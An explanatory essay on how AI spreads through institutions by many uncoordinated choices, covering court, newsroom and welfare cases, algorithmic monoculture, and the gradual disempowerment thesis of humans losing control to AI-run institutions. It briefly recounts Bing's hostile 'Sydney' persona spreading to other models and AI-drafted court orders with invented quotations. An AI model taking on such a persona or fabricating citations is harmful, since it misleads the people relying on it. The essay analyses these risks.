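# Decentralized Adoption of AI: Governing an Outcome That No One Decides

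## Many small choices and no overall decision

Decentralized adoption of AI is the spread of AI tools through an institution or a whole society by many separate choices, without anyone deciding how much AI will be used overall. Government offices, newsrooms and courts are all adopting AI at least partly in this way. A single choice to use a tool is often easy to defend, but nobody has to defend the combined result because nobody chose it.

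Three people might turn to AI in the same week. A benefits clerk with a long queue asks a chatbot whether a client on food aid can deduct the cost of traveling to the doctor, which depends on the client's age and disability status, and gets a reply in seconds. A local editor starts using an AI tool to write up reporters' notes so that the reporters can get out of the office. A judge's law clerk asks for an AI summary of a trial transcript several thousand pages long.

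The three are invented, but people in their positions do give these reasons. Government Executive (2026) quotes a former caseworker who compared the job to "an email inbox that's always full". The chatbot may well help. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) put 45 hard multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food-aid program, to 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles. Those who worked unaided got 49% right, while those who saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot that was 96 to 100% accurate scored 27 percentage points higher. Government clerks know the SNAP rules better than these outreach workers, who cover many programs at once, so the clerks might gain less. But a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds on the questions they found easiest.

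Chris Quinn of Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer is a real counterpart to the editor. His "AI rewrite desk" was working by mid-January 2026. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), the colleague who oversees the desk estimates that reporters file as many stories as before and have gained an extra day a week for reporting. That colleague has a stake in the desk's success.

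In December 2025, researchers led from Northwestern University surveyed 502 randomly selected US federal judges, and 112 replied. LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 61.6% of the 112 used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 5.4% did so daily. Each judge sets the AI policy for his or her own chambers, meaning the judge's office and staff, including law clerks. About a third permit AI, 20.4% prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it, and 24.1% have no official policy. One judge wrote of the staff, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI."

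With so few replies, the 61.6% is a rough figure. No meeting of judges voted for that level of adoption and no official approved it, and it became known because researchers counted. The courts' administrative office did issue interim guidance in July 2025 that allows judges and staff to use and experiment with AI tools, but individual judges have since made opposite choices.

An *adopter* is the person or body that decides whether to use a tool. In the scene above, the adopters are the clerk, the editor, and either the law clerk or the judge who sets the rule. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through a population of adopters over time. *Uncoordinated adoption* is diffusion in which each adopter decides separately and nobody decides the total. The *total outcome* is the resulting state of the whole institution or society, such as how courts reach and write their decisions once most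 chambers use AI for at least one task.

An *external cost* is a cost of one adopter's choice that falls on other people, so the adopter does not weigh it. For example, two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued court orders that their staff had drafted with AI. The orders misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that litigants spotted the errors and the judges then withdrew the orders. The staff had saved some time, but the litigants had to deal with the errors. Judges who had never used the tools were probably harmed too, since the committee's view is that such errors cast doubt on the accuracy of courts' decisions generally.

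### Three situations that look alike

AI adoption in government or the media covers at least three kinds of event, though people often speak of it as one. Only one of these kinds fully raises the problem of governing an outcome that no one decides.

**A single decision for all.** Michigan's health department has begun using an AI tool that reads SNAP cases line by line to check that payments are accurate. The department's chief operating officer explained this to a state senate subcommittee, according to the Daily Press article *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Whether or not the decision is wise, legislators know who is responsible for it and can question them.

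**Many independent choices.** In this case, many people decide, and no one's choice affects anyone else. For example, one judge in the Northwestern survey bars AI from case work but lets staff use it for a birthday poem. If every chambers in the country did the same, the combined effect would just be the sum of the effects in each one. So if each adopter judges their own case well, the choices together create no new problem.

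Many people decide, and each choice changes the situation the others face. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) opens with a case from ice hockey, after a player had suffered a grave head injury. Another player admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but said he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. A teammate of the injured man declared that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anyone said, but Schelling notes that he did not.

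Separate choices can leave everyone worse off, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 21 newspapers share a region. When one adopts an AI writing tool, it gains 10 units and each of the others loses 1, perhaps because readers come to trust local news a little less. Each newspaper is 10 units better off adopting than not, whatever the others do. So all 21 adopt, and each ends up with 10 − 20 = −10 units, whereas each would have had zero if none had adopted. If adoption did not harm the other newspapers, the same 21 choices would leave each one 10 units better off.

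Schelling also asked how many would have to hold back together to be better off for it. With these numbers the answer is 12. The nine adopters would then leave each abstaining paper at −9, slightly better than −10. But each of the 12 would still gain by quietly leaving the pact, which is why goodwill tends not to settle such cases and why the hockey player wanted a rule.

Real interactions need not be harmful, since one adopter's experience may save the next from a mistake. A case can also fit more than one category. Michigan's decision is a single choice within Michigan but one of many within the United States, where other states are making their own arrangements. New Hampshire, for instance, is working with Google's Gemini on unemployment claims, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Whether the states' choices affect one another is an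 empirical question.

### Tools that need a decision

The usual tools of public control apply to specific decisions. Licensing requires an application, a hearing requires a proposal, an impact assessment requires a project that has not started, and a lawsuit requires a defendant and something the defendant did.

The instruments can work when there is one system and one party responsible for it, as there was in Arkansas. The state used an algorithm to determine how much home-based care people received under Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The lawyer Kevin De Liban sued the state over the algorithm and won, Axios reports.

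The review an AI tool gets before a city employee can use it may depend on its price. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities. A full purchase requires a request for proposals, scoring by a committee, a negotiated contract and, in some cities, a city council vote. Purchases below a set price can skip nearly all of this. One procurement director explained that the threshold is meant to sort projects by risk, on the theory that the expensive ones are the riskiest. That may have been a fair rule for most office supplies, but ChatGPT has a free version, so in some cities an employee can start using it for city business without telling anyone. An IT director said of purchases below the threshold, "It's not routed through a centralized control mechanism."

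AI tools can avoid procurement checks in other ways. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) describes a city that ran a parking study in a historically over-policed neighborhood. The pilot fell below the value threshold because it covered only one square. In other cases, a supplier added AI to a contract that didn't originally include it, or an agency built the tool itself instead of buying it.

Impact assessment has had trouble even with large, visible projects. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that it has rarely guided decisions in advance, as its designers hoped it would, and has often been reduced to a procedural requirement. With a free chatbot, there may be no point at which anyone would think to start an assessment. Three of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had set up special AI reviews, which begin when an employee asks for one.

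Even when an adopter's mistake comes to light, the correction tends to be as local as the choice was. After the faulty orders, Judge Wingate began requiring a second independent review of every draft in his chambers, with the cited cases printed out and attached. Judge Neals banned the use of AI to draft opinions and orders in his own chambers.

This pattern is not inevitable. A government can create a point of decision where none existed if it is willing to slow its staff down. One city in the Johnson study sends anything involving a vendor, including donations, through central review. Another runs its AI review inside the purchasing system that staff already use, and an analyst there was fairly confident of catching whatever came in.

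### Collingridge's dilemma

Anyone who creates such a moment must still choose when it happens. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, "control has become costly and slow", in a sentence from the book that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Control becomes harder because people rearrange their work around the technology, and because those who profit from it gain a reason to resist change.

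Scattered adoption worsens the early half of Collingridge's dilemma by adding ignorance of present use to ignorance of future effects. A judge may not know whether the staff use AI, and a city IT department may learn of a tool only after a colleague has bought it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes that generative AI has also spread faster than personal computers or the commercial internet did, and warns that it may become entrenched before anyone has examined it properly. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), many of its risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

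Later experience suggests that the dilemma is real and that societies often get around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites civil aviation, where a limited number of competent organizations run highly standardized equipment and share what they learn. It finds control harder for versatile technologies that many people use in many ways, and hardest when the technology also has no clear boundary, giving artificial intelligence as an example. The US judiciary has run into this boundary problem. Its effort to write rules for AI has stalled partly over how to define the term, and officials are close to shelving it, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

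Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless either. As Genus and Stirling recount, he advised preferring technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct, keeping several options open, and favoring many small units over a few large ones. He was warning about technologies like nuclear power and the space shuttle, which had long lead times and huge sunk costs. By those measures an editor's chatbot looks harmless, since the editor can cancel it next month. But he also named competition as an obstacle, because rivals can become so focused on improving along one path that they stop looking at others. His work therefore gives some support both to people who welcome scattered adoption and to people who fear it.

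### Where the three views part

One view is that sensible individual choices can add up to harm that nobody chose. The economist Alfred Kahn raised this worry in a 1966 essay on small decisions, and it recurs in the recent thesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions. Another view is that scattered adoption is a safeguard, because errors stay small, adopters watch one another, and no single mistake is imposed on everyone. A third view is that a few owners, funders and suppliers (the companies that sell or host the tools) do decide the outcome, because they set the terms of what appear to be thousands of free choices.

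These views disagree about facts as much as values, and the disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. *Are the choices separate?* Quinn chose to set up his rewrite desk, but the tool is a version of ChatGPT that the paper's corporate parent, Advance Local, provides. Michigan chose its case reader while working to comply with a federal law that makes states pay part of SNAP benefits according to their error rates.

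2. *Can an adopter refuse?* A fifth of the surveyed judges prohibit AI in chambers, so at least some adopters can. A newspaper that is losing money to rivals may be less free than a judge.

3. *Does one choice push the next?* This is the test for interacting choices, and the safeguard view does not need the answer to be no. It needs the push to carry lessons more often than pressure. Several of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied borrow contract language from a coalition of local governments, which is a push of the helpful kind.

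4. *Can adoption be undone?* If leaving is cheap, a bad total outcome is a passing problem. The fear is lock-in, where leaving costs each adopter more than staying even if all would prefer something else.

5. *Which levers work?* A lever is any means by which a body can change the total outcome, such as a purchase rule, a price, a duty or a ban. People who fear the sum of small choices tend to want what the hockey player wanted, a rule that binds everyone at once. To defenders of scattered adoption, that same rule is a way of making one large mistake in place of many small ones. And if a few suppliers really set the terms, a rule aimed at thousands of clerks and editors has the wrong address.

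## The view that sensible choices add up to harm nobody chose

Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains in May 1959. The trains were slow and uncomfortable but ran in all weather. People drove, flew or took the bus when conditions were good, and the railroad could not survive on the remaining fares. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*, the closure dismayed commuters, though their own choices had caused it. The closure also gave Alfred Kahn, who worked at Cornell University in Ithaca, the idea for his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", whose title has become a common name for the problem.

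Kahn's explanation is a mismatch of scale. Each traveler chose only how to make one trip, and no single trip could sink the railroad. The railroad made one large, more or less permanent decision based on thousands of those trips, and nobody ever put that decision to the travelers. A hundred people's separate choices can thus lead the market to a result that the same hundred would have voted down. In Kahn's words, "the consumer can be victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which he chooses.

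Kahn proposed asking each resident how much he or she would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running, and comparing that with what the resident actually spends on them. With invented figures, 10,000 residents might each pledge $20 a year but spend only $8 on the odd winter trip. If the line costs $150,000 a year to run, the $200,000 in pledges would cover it but the $80,000 in fares would not, so the trains stop even though the town values them at more than they cost. Kahn reported that he would have pledged more than he spent. That is one economist's introspection, and people may pledge more than they would actually pay. But the same mechanism could operate outside Ithaca, with any service that people value having in reserve but are charged for only when they use it.

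The ecologist William Odum found the same pattern where the thing at stake had no market. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared, one small tract at a time. Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, points out that nobody planned this and guesses that the public would have voted to keep the marshes. He wanted stronger agencies above the local level to decide openly what should happen to the whole. He also admitted that such agencies get caught up in bureaucracy and end up leaving the matter to lower levels by default.

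On this view, AI tools put many people in the position of Ithaca's trains, including the reporter who knows the county, the caseworker who can settle a hard case without software, and the law clerk who has read the whole transcript. People who use the tools assume that someone like this will still be around when the tools fail, but choosing the tools doesn't help pay to keep those people on.

### A hundred newsrooms

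Kahn's travelers did not foresee the closure. The 21 newspapers in the earlier example could foresee a bad combined result and still produced it, but in that example the best number of adopters was zero. A second model, also with invented numbers, covers the case where some adoption is good but separate choices lead to too much of it.

Suppose 100 newsrooms compete for the same readers. A newsroom that adopts an AI writing tool gains 3 units, minus 0.05 for each other newsroom that has adopted it, because the extra stories compete for the same readers' time. A newsroom that doesn't adopt it gains 0. With n adopters, each gains 3 − 0.05 × (n − 1).

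| Adopters | Gain to each adopter | Total gain | Change in total from the last to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.55 | 25.5 | +2.1 |
| 30 | 1.55 | 46.5 | +0.1 |
| 31 | 1.50 | 46.5 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.80 | 36.0 | −1.4 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 3.0 | −2.9 |
| 61 | 0 | 0 | −3.0 |

Newsrooms gain by joining until about the 61st, whose gain is 0, and by then everyone else's gain has also fallen to 0. The total gain peaks much earlier, at 46.5 with 30 or 31 adopters. The 45th newsroom, for example, gains 0.8 by joining but reduces the gain of each of the 44 already there by 0.05, or 2.2 in all, so the total drops by 1.4. Its editor has reason to consider only the newsroom's own gain when deciding whether to join.

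No newsroom here has made a mistake, and none ends up worse off than before the tool existed, but competition has eliminated a total gain of 46.5 that they could have kept. Agreeing to stop at 30 adopters would be hard, because those 30 would gain 1.55 each while the other 70 gained nothing, so all 100 would want to be among the 30. A charge on adopters could in principle hold the number down.

The model's weak point is that its total counts newsrooms but not readers. When firms adopt a good machine, competition ordinarily erodes their profits and customers tend to benefit. If readers end up with better local news, a total of 0 for the newsrooms is no disaster. The view therefore needs a further claim, such as that the extra stories are worth little to readers, or that the lost money had been paying for reporting. Only evidence can settle whether such a claim holds for real newspapers, and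 whether a newspaper that stays out can count on getting 0 rather than less.

### Better tools and worse decisions

Harm can also arise when every adopter picks an excellent tool and they all pick the same one. A good applicant might apply to two employers whose screeners each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If the screeners' mistakes are unrelated, both reject her 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If both employers then switch to a single tool that wrongly rejects only 8% of good applicants, each becomes more accurate. But the tool makes the same mistakes at both, so both reject her 8% of the time. Out of 1,000 good applicants, both employers now reject 80, up from 10.

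When many decision makers rely on the same model, they make the same errors. Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*, borrowing a word from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone has planted the same crop.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers, as well as applicants, can lose when firms share a hiring algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and neither can see the candidates' true value. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the human evaluators, that each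 firm will prefer whatever its rival does, even though the two firms would have hired better people on average if both had used their human evaluators.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human evaluator. If a firm's rival uses the algorithm, the firm does better with its own human evaluator. When it hires second, the algorithm's list gives it only that list's second choice, while a human evaluator gives it the first choice from a new ranking of the remaining candidates. For the same reason, a committee hiring two people would do better to meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the firm does equally well with either, given that its rival uses the algorithm. But a firm with a human evaluator does worse against a rival with the algorithm than against a rival with a human evaluator, because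 a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. At that point, therefore, both firms are worse off using the algorithm than if neither had it. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers to use it, although both would still be better off if neither had it.

The loss can be tiny. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates, the shared algorithm reduces the value of the hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Some standard ways of modeling ranking errors give no loss. The result therefore depends on the two conditions, and the theorem shows that a loss is possible rather than usual. Kleinberg and Raghavan worry that a loss of this size could go unnoticed, since it can occur without a sudden failure that would draw attention to it.

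*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that with any number of firms and tools, selfish choices still produce at least half of the best possible total. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) The proof compares a stable selfish outcome, in which no firm gains by switching tools, with the best outcome. If earlier firms have already taken at least half the value of the best outcome's hires by the time each firm's turn comes, that value is already in the selfish total. Otherwise, more than half is still available, and the firms could collect it by switching to the tools they would use in the best outcome. Since no firm gains by switching, together they must already earn at least that much.

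Kleinberg and colleagues find the result reassuring. It rules out a collapse in this hiring game, as long as each tool is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The guarantee weakens if the tools are systematically biased, and disappears in extreme cases. It also does not carry over to other games, such as the one in which the 100 newsrooms end up with 0 out of a possible 46.5.

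Raghavan has since co-written a defense of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object to examples like the two screeners because the number of jobs does not depend on how employers rank people. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten of them will be out of work whether the employers share one ranking or use 90. A candidate who comes second at one firm may well be first in line at the next. The jump from 1% to 8% in the two-screener example occurs because each employer hires everyone the screener passes, which creates more jobs when the screeners disagree. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm is easier to check for discrimination than many.

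They still find some objections to monoculture compelling, perhaps most of all that a shared system learns too little. A hiring platform that shows recruiters only the candidates who look best so far may never collect the evidence that it has misjudged someone. In their simulations, 1,000 people choose one after another between two options, each taking whichever has done better so far. When they all share one record, they fail to find the better option more often than when separate groups keep separate records.

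The point about fixed numbers seems right for jobs, and it matters for how far the monoculture worry reaches. But many public decisions are not rationed. Food aid in the United States is open to anyone who qualifies, so wrongly refusing one person does not free a place for another. The two screeners there are the caseworker who decides and the colleague who reviews the refusal. If both use the same tool, the 8% is a loss with no matching gain for anyone else. The reviewer may not catch the tool's mistakes either, since the Los Angeles caseworkers often followed wrong suggestions on questions they otherwise found easy.

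### Whether different models make different mistakes

Adopters could avoid all this by using different tools, if the tools really differed. But evidence so far suggests that models from rival companies share many of their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* and two other recent works address this in different ways.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Leaving out questions whose answers may have been in the models' training data made no real difference.

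These figures can be applied to the example of the two screeners. The chance that both err is p² + r × p × (1 − p), where p is each one's error rate and r the correlation. Two *different* tools that each err 8% of the time, with r at 0.77, would both reject the good applicant about 6.3% of the time, so having two suppliers barely helps her. Human screeners are not independent either, as Hedden and Raghavan stress, because people share prejudices and read the same résumés. With a 10% error rate and the human range for r, both would reject her between 1.9% and 3.7% of the time, not 1%. The gap between people and tools shrinks from eightfold to about two or three. This is a rough guide, because it applies a correlation measured on forecasts to yes-or-no decisions.

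GPT-4o is now an old model, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that better models do not make more varied mistakes. When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer, and this tendency is stronger among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Part of the reason may be that some wrong answers are closer to the truth, so any good model is more likely to choose them. Another part is probably how companies build the models. According to *Monocultural Biases* (2026), companies train most leading models on the same large public collections of text, such as Common Crawl, and one study traced much of the similarity to the later training stage in which companies adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers.

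The best field evidence comes from older screening algorithms used in hiring, not from chatbots. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4 million applications from 3 million people to employers that all used one vendor's software. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. About 26% of applications from Black applicants, and 15% of those from Asian applicants, went to positions where the software's recommendations disadvantaged their group by US employment discrimination standards.

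It is hard to know how much of the 4% is harm. Some people apply for ten jobs they are not suited to, and ten careful human screeners would reject them as well. Showing that the software shut out good applicants would require a measure of how good they were. But Bommasani and colleagues do establish that one vendor's judgments can follow a person from employer to employer, and that this happened without any employer deciding it should.

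### Gradual disempowerment

Under monoculture, people still run the institutions, but some of the decisions get worse. The gradual disempowerment thesis is that people could stop running the institutions at all. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer it as an alternative to the familiar story in which an AI system turns against its makers and seizes control. They argue that people could lose control just because companies, officials and ordinary users follow their own incentives, without any plot by an AI or sudden jump in what AI can do.

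The argument starts with the question of why economies, cultures and states have served people as well as they have, though imperfectly. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason is that these systems could not run without people. Even brutal regimes needed workers, taxpayers and guards, which gave people some hold over them, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually fell. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

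Most people can buy coffee because they can earn money, and the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it earn money by doing so. Pay for work has held at about 60% of US output for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. If AI systems can do nearly all mental work, people may have little other work to move to. Less money would then reach people as wages, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

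Firms would have many reasons to go along with this. One that insists on close human oversight could lose to one that does not. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a person takes years to train. Labor law and payroll taxes add to the cost of employing people and mostly don't apply to software. And once students and employers expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, so AI takes it over sooner. In the milder version of the outcome, people stay comfortable but direct a shrinking share of what the economy does. In the harsher one, they compete with AI systems for land and energy and cannot afford necessities, even though economic statistics make their society look rich.

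Ideas and customs have spread from person to person, so beliefs tended to die out if they ruined the people who held them. AI systems can now write, recommend and converse, and an idea that spreads among machines depends less on whether it benefits the people who hold it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on a moody, sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The character did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

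The state has depended on people for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for the officials who apply its rules, and those people can withhold their cooperation. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a clerk can apply a harsh rule leniently. If AI systems produce most of the taxable wealth, watch the streets and handle the paperwork, a government loses its reasons to keep people educated, content and on its side. Elections might continue, with politicians asking AI systems what to propose, how to draft it and what existing law says. The closest existing case is the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or similar sources and can give its citizens less attention.

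One objection is that the three systems would keep one another in check, as when governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues answer that these connections can carry bad influence as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape law and culture. Trying to fix one system can also move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves the wage problem but makes people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. A state that polices AI-made propaganda gains power over what citizens hear. Because the incentive to replace people applies in all three systems at once, none can be relied on to repair the others.

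This is also why they think the loss could not be reversed. People have corrected their institutions before by withholding labor, money, votes, obedience or attention, and withholding these would have lost its force. Kahn's townspeople could in theory have got their trains back by paying for them, but on this account, people who finally got to vote on the combined result of their choices would find that their vote no longer counted for much. Anyone who held back from using AI along the way would have lost ground to someone who didn't, and a country that gave up the gains of AI to protect its citizens might become weaker than its rivals.

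### What critics can say against it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the harm might not be noticed and stopped, because the numbers people usually watch could look excellent throughout. Output would be rising. In one simplified projection they include, wages also rise for a while and collapse only shortly before AI can do every task. By then the companies that gain most would have money to spend on politics and public opinion. Rules that limited AI would cost something, and the more they cost, the harder people would work to get around them.

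That answer gives better reasons to doubt that people would stop the harm than to doubt that they would notice it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list things one could measure, such as the share of output produced by AI, the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and how much widely read material people still write. Measuring these doesn't require a new science. A society that tracked them would have warning, though it might still fail to act.

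Another objection is that people who own the machines do not need wages, because shares and pensions would pay them and property law would protect the shares. Kulveit and colleagues answer with an example from the writer Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocrats owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to the new entrepreneurs. The example is a fair warning about the milder version of the view, in which people slip in relative standing. It is weaker evidence for the harsh version, since the aristocrats lost mostly influence and did not go hungry.

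Many researchers hope to solve the problem of AI risk by making each AI system do what its user intends. Kulveit and colleagues say this would not be enough, and the example of the 100 newsrooms shows why. A perfectly faithful AI adviser would tell the 45th editor to adopt, because adopting would benefit the newsroom. But the newsrooms got into trouble because they failed to agree, and AI advisers could conceivably help people bargain and keep to a deal. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates of this sort, so it is odd to treat faithful AI as no help at all. How much it would help depends on whether people use it to make agreements or only to compete harder.

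The thesis depends most on the claim that institutions serve people because they need them, and the evidence for that claim is mixed. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has stayed one. Retired people in rich countries do little paid work but have a lot of political influence. A defender can answer that Norway still depends on its citizens' labor and taxes, and that workers vote for pensions because they expect to grow old. Neither example involves a society that could do without its people altogether, so neither settles the question. But both suggest that rights can outlast the bargaining power that won them, at least for some time, and the argument for irreversibility holds only if that time is short.

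Nobody has good grounds for saying how much time is left before the point of no return. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, puts it 15 to 35 years off, but the figures come from a simulation, not from data on any government. Kulveit and colleagues give no date. They say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing the outcome, but that intervention is still possible.

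## The view that scattered adoption is a safeguard

Kahn and Odum both wanted someone to look at the whole and decide. The economist Friedrich Hayek doubted that anyone could see the whole well enough, and in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) he argued against central planning of the economy. The facts a planner needs, he wrote, exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in many people's heads. Some of this knowledge is mundane, such as a shipper's knowledge of which freighters are sailing half empty, and much of it goes out of date before anyone could write it down. Statistics don't solve the problem, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in ways that matter locally.

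A national agency could find out how often a chatbot answers food-aid questions correctly on average. But it would probably not know that half of one benefits office's clients are farm workers with irregular pay, or that the only clerk who understands those cases retires in June.

Hayek didn't think local knowledge was enough. People also need information about conditions elsewhere, and in a market they get it from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of buyers use less of it without knowing why. Most of the external costs of AI have no price. The fee an editor pays for a writing tool doesn't reflect readers' loss of trust in a neighboring newspaper. So Hayek gives a good reason to let offices judge their own use of AI, but much less reason to expect the overall outcome to be good.

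The political scientist Charles Lindblom applied a similar doubt to government. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), he described the textbook way to make policy, which is to settle the goals, list every option and work out all the consequences. He thought nobody could do this for a complicated problem. Officials instead compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one and see what happens. Small steps don't require forecasts that nobody can make, and officials can often reverse them before they do much damage. Agencies also watch one another, so one may defend a value that another neglects. An editor who tries an AI tool with one team for three months is muddling through in this sense.

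Lindblom admitted that the method overlooks good policies that no chain of small steps leads to. A worse difficulty for AI is that small steps can together lead to one that none of the people taking them can reverse, as happened to Ithaca's travelers.

What political scientists call *polycentric* governance, in which many centers of authority overlap and are partly independent, lies between control by one authority and everyone deciding for themselves. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying it. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared American police forces and found that small departments served similar neighborhoods at least as well as large ones, though jobs such as laboratory work went better when many departments shared a big laboratory. A similar split might suit AI, with shared testing of tools and local decisions about their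 use.

Ostrom later studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had kept them going without a state takeover or private owners. The users had rules about who could take what, monitored one another, and punished offenders, mildly at first. Her work is therefore hard to cite in support of leaving AI adoption to itself, where such monitoring can be missing. For example, outside researchers had to find out how many federal judges use AI.

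*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Ostrom's principles to companies that use AI agents (AI systems that act with some independence). Competition between groups tends to spread whatever helps a group do well, but competition within a group can reward members who gain at the others' expense. The group's rules determine which effect is stronger, so the best practice will not necessarily win when groups run separate trials.

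### Why organizations might absorb AI slowly

The best-known version of this view for AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society a great deal over several decades. They separate stages that people often run together. *Invention* produces a new method, such as the large language model. *Innovation* turns the method into products, such as a tool that drafts benefit notices. People and organizations then have to adopt the product, and *diffusion* continues as more of them do so and as working habits, organizations and laws change around it.

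They separate the stages because different things slow each one. A laboratory can greatly improve a model without any hospital changing how it treats patients. Benefits and harms mostly come when people put AI to use, and at that point many people can shape, delay or refuse it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a reply to critics, Narayanan and Kapoor call these chances to intervene "many points of leverage". This is why they worry less than others do about how quickly the models improve.

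Safety concerns slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistics with a handful of inputs, and none used the kind of model behind chatbots. Complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic supplied hospitals with a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected conclusions doctors had already reached. Narayanan and Kapoor take the case as a reason for slow adoption, but it also shows hospitals adopting a faulty tool.

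The other thing that slows adoption is the need to reorganize work. Electric motors did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came once owners laid out their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained. Each industry had to learn this by experiment. Much of what an organization knows is unwritten, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect each one to have to work out for itself how to use AI. This is close to Hayek's point about knowledge.

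### Whether adoption has been slow

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Best Practice AI's *AI Intelligence Brief* (2026) reports a survey of 750 executives in which more than half of firms had invested in AI, and estimates that US workers who use it save 6% of their time, or 2.5 hours a week. The earlier figure is a share of everyone's working hours and the later one is time saved by users only, so we can't tell from them how fast use has grown. But saving 2.5 hours a week implies more than occasional use.

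McKinsey (2026), citing a Business Insider report, describes workers, especially software developers, who finish tasks much faster at companies that can't yet measure a gain. Most organizations are still struggling to fit AI into their workflows and train their employees. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from the history of the electric motor.

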